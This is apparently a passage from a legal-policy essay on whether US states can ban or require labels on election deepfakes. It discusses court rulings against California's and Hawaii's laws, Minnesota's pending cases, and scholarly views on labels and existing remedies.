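Ferraro said that regulators without special deepfake laws had relied on existing ones, and he cited the adage "if it is illegal without AI, it is illegal with AI." His example was a 2024 FTC rule against impersonating businesses and government agencies, which the commission has proposed extending to individuals. The First Amendment does not protect fraud, so a scammer who clones a grandson's voice to ask for bail money has no serious free-speech defence.

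Ferraro did not mention election bans at the hearing, but that proves little because the hearing was about fraud against older people. The adage doesn't cover those bans either. It means only that using AI does not excuse a person from defamation or fraud, so a candidate could still sue over the fake bribery confession. Something legal without AI could still be illegal with it. For example, a campaign worker who lies in a leaflet about a candidate's tax policy may be breaking no law, but the adage doesn't settle whether a state may punish the same lie in a fake video.

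## Do courts and other legal commentators agree with him?

Two federal district courts have since ruled on election deepfakes, both against the state. In his remarks on election laws from 2019 to 2021, before either ruling, Ferraro did not predict how a court would decide. The courts and most commentators largely agree with him that broad definitions are a problem and that existing law is useful.

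### Can a state ban election deepfakes?

Lawyers were already divided in 2019 over AB 730, the California bill that let candidates sue over unlabelled deepfakes. Erwin Chemerinsky, dean of the law school at the University of California, Berkeley, defended the bill as constitutional. Its requirement of actual malice, which defamation law also imposes for public figures, is a good argument for his view. But the comparison with defamation is limited, because AB 730 also covered fakes that deceived voters without damaging anyone's reputation. The American Civil Liberties Union in California opposed the bill, warning that it would confuse voters, invite malicious lawsuits and suppress speech.

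Stewart and Littau, who regard *Alvarez* as the main obstacle to such laws, describe a Georgia bill that went much further. It would have made it a felony, with at least two years in prison, to create or distribute AI-generated content with intent to manipulate an election. The Georgia House passed it in 2024 with strong support from both parties. When opponents in the state Senate called it an attack on memes and satire, a co-sponsor used AI to make a recording in which two of them seemed to support it. The recording was meant to show the danger of deepfakes, but it was also a deepfake used to make a political argument. The bill died without a Senate vote.

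The main court case began with a mock campaign advertisement published in July 2024 by Christopher Kohls, who posts political videos as "Mr Reagan". In it, an AI copy of Kamala Harris's voice calls her "the ultimate diversity hire". Kohls labelled the video as parody, but Elon Musk shared it without saying so. Governor Gavin Newsom responded that manipulating a voice like this should be illegal, as Spoto (2025) reported in *Musk-Challenged California Anti-Deepfake Law Struck by Judge*. On September 17 Newsom signed AB 2839, which covers people who post election deepfakes, and AB 2655, which covers the large platforms that host them. Kohls sued within minutes, according to *Kohls v. Bonta* (2024), a page on the case by his lawyers at the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute.

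AB 2839 applied to digitally created or altered media that a reasonable person would take for an authentic record. It prohibited fakes of candidates and elected officials that were "reasonably likely" to harm their reputation or electoral prospects, and some fakes of election officials and voting equipment. Anyone who received such a fake could sue and claim damages, even from someone who had only reposted it.

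In August 2025, Judge John Mendez of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California struck down the law in *Kohls v. Bonta*. He accepted that California had a compelling interest in protecting its elections. The state had cited real examples, such as robocalls that imitated Joe Biden's voice and told people not to vote in New Hampshire's 2024 primary. But he found that California had not used the least restrictive means. He listed several narrower options, including a law against falsehoods that cause voter interference or intimidation, a law against false statements about when and where to vote, and a right to sue limited to candidates who had suffered harm. The state could also fund public education or rely on fact-checking.

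Under those narrower laws, the Biden robocall would still be illegal because it interfered with voting. The candidate in the fake bribery clip could still sue because the clip damages her reputation. The fake announcement of an unpopular tax would probably be legal, even if she lost the election because of it.

Mendez also objected that the law discriminated by viewpoint. It prohibited fakes that made a candidate look corrupt but allowed equally deceptive fakes that made her look heroic. He held that viewpoint discrimination affects every application of a law, so California could not save AB 2839 by pointing to the defamatory or fraudulent clips that it validly covered.

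He also found the law vague. A fake video of a candidate calling for open borders might please her supporters and repel everyone else, so nobody can say in advance whether it will harm her prospects. At oral argument, the state's lawyer would not say whether the law covered the Harris video, although Newsom had already said publicly that he had made it illegal.

The ruling is least convincing on timing. California's expert said that political deepfakes stick in people's minds and spread too fast for the government to correct. Mendez preferred the evidence of the plaintiffs' expert, who said that crowdsourced fact-checking on social media was already working at scale. Such fact-checking hardly deals with a clip released the night before the vote. Under strict scrutiny, though, the state has to prove that the alternatives would fail, and Mendez found that California had not explored any.

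The Electronic Privacy Information Center (2025), a privacy group, filed a brief supporting California. It compared AB 2839 to laws against impersonating officials and misusing a person's likeness but admitted, as Mendez noted, that AB 2839 "sweeps more broadly" than those laws.

The injunction protects only the named plaintiffs from California's enforcement of AB 2839. They are Kohls, the satirical website The Babylon Bee and the content creator Kelly Chang Rickert. Anyone else who posted the bribery clip could cite the court's reasoning as a defence but could not rely on its order.

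AB 2655 failed for a different reason. It required large platforms to remove some election deepfakes within 72 hours of a report and to label others. Mendez ruled on August 5, 2025 that Section 230 overrides the law, and he did not decide whether it violates the First Amendment. California then agreed not to enforce AB 2655 against any service that Section 230 protects. The state's appeal to the Ninth Circuit is about this law, according to *Answering Brief of Plaintiff-Appellee X Corp* (2026), filed in March by the owner of the social network X. The free-speech groups Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression and TechFreedom (2026) also urged the court to affirm. The Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute reports that other challengers have asked the Ninth Circuit to rule against AB 2655 on First Amendment grounds too. Its page listed no decision as of August 2026.

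X's brief contains an example close to Ferraro's worry about ordinary editing. In August 2024 the Harris campaign posted a five-second clip of JD Vance saying that Democrats want to attack Republicans as anti-union "and sometimes the shoe fits". The words were real, but the clip stopped just before he added that the shoe did not fit him or Donald Trump. X argued that it could not tell whether AB 2655 covered the clip. X had an interest in making the law look unworkable, but the example is fair.

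The ruling from Hawaii supports him more directly. Hawaii's Act 191 made it a crime to distribute "materially deceptive media" in reckless disregard of the risk of harming a candidate or changing how people vote. It applied from February of every election year until the general election, and it covered media made with AI or any "digital technology". In *Babylon Bee v. Lopez* (2026), the challengers argued that this undefined term could include any alteration of an image, however minor, and Judge Shanlyn Park of the U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii agreed that it was sweeping. The state's lawyer also conceded that the Act covered a private message seen by one person.

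Park held the Act overbroad and vague, and found that it failed strict scrutiny for much the same reasons as California's law. The two sides' experts nearly agreed on public education. Hawaii's expert accepted that better media literacy helps people spot political deepfakes, and objected mainly that teaching it would cost more than a ban. Park answered that a state may not sacrifice speech for efficiency. She permanently barred state officials from enforcing the Act on January 30, 2026, three days before it was due to apply again. Calvert (2026), in *Regulating Political Deepfakes*, welcomed the decision as an important victory for satire.

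Ferraro also recommended public education, but as good policy. Park treated its availability as a reason Hawaii could not punish speech, an argument Ferraro has not made.

Minnesota's ban on election deepfakes has survived so far, but on procedural grounds. The law makes it a crime to share a realistic deepfake without the depicted person's consent within 90 days before an election, with intent to injure a candidate or influence the result. A 2024 amendment extended the period covered and made convicted candidates forfeit their office. Kohls challenged the law together with Mary Franson, a state legislator who had reshared Musk's unlabelled post of the Harris video. In February 2026 the Eighth Circuit refused to block the law while the case continues (The Volokh Conspiracy, *No Preliminary Injunction in Challenge to Minnesota Election Deepfake Law*, 2026). Kohls had no standing because his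 parody label took his videos outside the law's definition of a deepfake. Franson had standing, but she had waited sixteen months to sue over a law she had voted for. The court expressly declined to give guidance on whether the law is constitutional.

That question may depend on the same evidence about counterspeech that decided the California and Hawaii cases. One of Minnesota's two experts, Jeff Hancock, submitted a declaration saying that free speech was not enough to counteract deepfakes. It cited an article that ChatGPT had invented, and the judge struck the whole declaration, according to the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Kohls v. Ellison* (2024). The case is now on hold for possible coordination with a separate challenge by X. In that challenge, the judge ruled that X had no standing to raise Section 230 because it had not shown that it spreads deepfakes with intent to influence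 elections, according to MediaPost's *Judge Narrows Musk's Challenge To Minnesota Deep Fake Law*.

Some commentators have mistaken *Ex parte Stafford* for a ruling against Texas's deepfake ban. The case concerned the neighbouring "true source" provision, which makes it a crime to misrepresent who a campaign communication comes from. A person can violate that provision without a fake video, by mailing a leaflet in a rival's name, but not by posting the bribery clip under his own name. A challenger to the deepfake ban could still draw on the decision, since both provisions require an intent to injure a candidate or influence an election. Texas would reply that its deepfake ban also requires an intent to deceive and applies for only 30 days.

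### Do labels solve the problem?

Disclosure laws far outnumber bans, so the courts' view of labels affects more statutes than their view of bans. AB 2839 let satirists publish if they stated that the media had been manipulated for satire or parody. On a video, the notice had to be in large type and stay on screen throughout. Mendez wrote that a mandatory disclaimer "would kill the joke", and he found that the required notice would often fill the whole screen.

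California asked Judge Mendez to review the notice under the more lenient test that courts apply to campaign finance disclosures. He refused, holding that a law compelling non-commercial speech must pass strict scrutiny even if the compelled words are true. If other courts follow him, even a short, modest label will need strong justification. The state then suggested that he delete the type-size rule and keep the rest. Mendez replied that, with the general ban gone, satirists would have to label their jokes while people trying to deceive voters would not have to label anything.

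The judge changed his mind about the disclaimer rule for audio-only media. His preliminary order of October 2024 suggested that the rule might stand even if the rest of the law fell. He may have thought it less of a burden because a spoken notice does not cover up a picture. In 2025 he struck the rule down with the rest of the law, because it applied to candidates who post deepfakes of themselves and so singled out one kind of speaker.

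Whether the Harris video broke a state's deepfake law depended on how the legislature used labels. Kohls's own parody label, whose wording and size he could choose, was enough to put the video outside Minnesota's law. The same video would have broken California's law because it did not carry the prescribed notice. Minnesota's approach burdens satirists less, but it does little for people like Franson who share a clip after someone else has removed the label.

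Hawaii's label rule was stricter than California's in at least one way. Anyone who edited existing footage had to cite the original sources, in addition to displaying a notice in letters as large as the largest text on screen. One of the plaintiffs, Dawn O'Brien, wanted to post an AI image of Governor Josh Green holding a sign that read "Satire and parody require labels." She said she would stay silent rather than add a disclaimer.

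Jeff Kosseff, a scholar of online speech, makes a broader objection in his 2023 book *Liar in a Crowded Theater*, which argues against giving the government more power over false speech in general. A smaller or better-designed label would not resolve his objection, because a court or an official would still have to decide which clips are deceptive enough to need one.

Ferraro has taken no position on whether labels cure the constitutional problem. He supports provenance tools, a position close to Stewart and Littau's proposal that AI companies watermark their output and online services label it. But people who want to deceive voters can use tools that don't add watermarks.

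### Are new laws needed?

In 2018, before any state had passed a deepfake statute, David Greene of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, argued that existing law already covered faked videos. Matthew Feeney, then at the Cato Institute, warned in 2021 that deepfake laws could create more problems than they solved. Courts have since used the argument about existing law in assessing whether deepfake laws are constitutional. Mendez pointed to privacy claims, copyright and defamation as remedies that California already had. Hawaii defended Act 191 by arguing that much of what it restricted was defamatory anyway, but Park took this as a reason to doubt that the state needed the Act.

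Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron took a middle position in *Deep Fakes*, their 2019 article in the *California Law Review*. They opposed a flat ban because the technology has many good uses, but they doubted that lawsuits would be enough, because victims often cannot identify who made a fake and the maker may live abroad. They proposed letting platforms keep their Section 230 protection only if they take reasonable steps against unlawful uses of their services. Congress would have to make that change, since the AB 2655 ruling suggests that a state can't get around Section 230 with its own removal law.

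Ferraro partly shares Greene's confidence in old remedies, but he never said that they made new statutes unnecessary. Chesney and Citron's doubt is also a problem for his advice that companies go to court, because a right to sue is of little use when the victim cannot identify the person responsible.

In a 2020 article in the *Yale Journal of Law and Technology*, Marc Jonathan Blitz makes the most developed argument for treating deepfakes differently from other lies. When Xavier Alvarez claimed to have won a medal, he asked his listeners to take his word for it, and they could judge how far to trust him. A deepfake works more like forged evidence. Viewers of the bribery clip think they are seeing the event for themselves, so distrusting the person who posted it may not protect them. Blitz concludes that some deepfakes may therefore deserve less protection than ordinary false statements.

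Blitz's distinction would give states a way around *Alvarez*, but a court would still need to ask whether the maker meant people to believe the fake, because film dramas and realistic parodies also fabricate recordings. The plaintiffs' expert in the Hawaii case disputed the distinction's premise, saying that written misinformation can be just as convincing and spread just as fast. Mendez did not discuss Blitz's theory, but he wrote that free-speech principles do not change when technology does, which is hard to reconcile with it.

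New laws against sexual deepfakes have a stronger legal basis, though companies are challenging some of those too. In May 2026, Minnesota banned "nudification", the use of AI to make fake nude images of real people, with only one legislator voting against the ban. X.AI, the developer of the chatbot Grok, sued in July, five days before the ban took effect. A federal judge has twice refused to block it, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office (*Judge again denies X.AI’s attempt to block Minnesota’s AI nudification ban*, 2026). In the second ruling, the judge reasoned that a company facing irreparable harm would have sued sooner.
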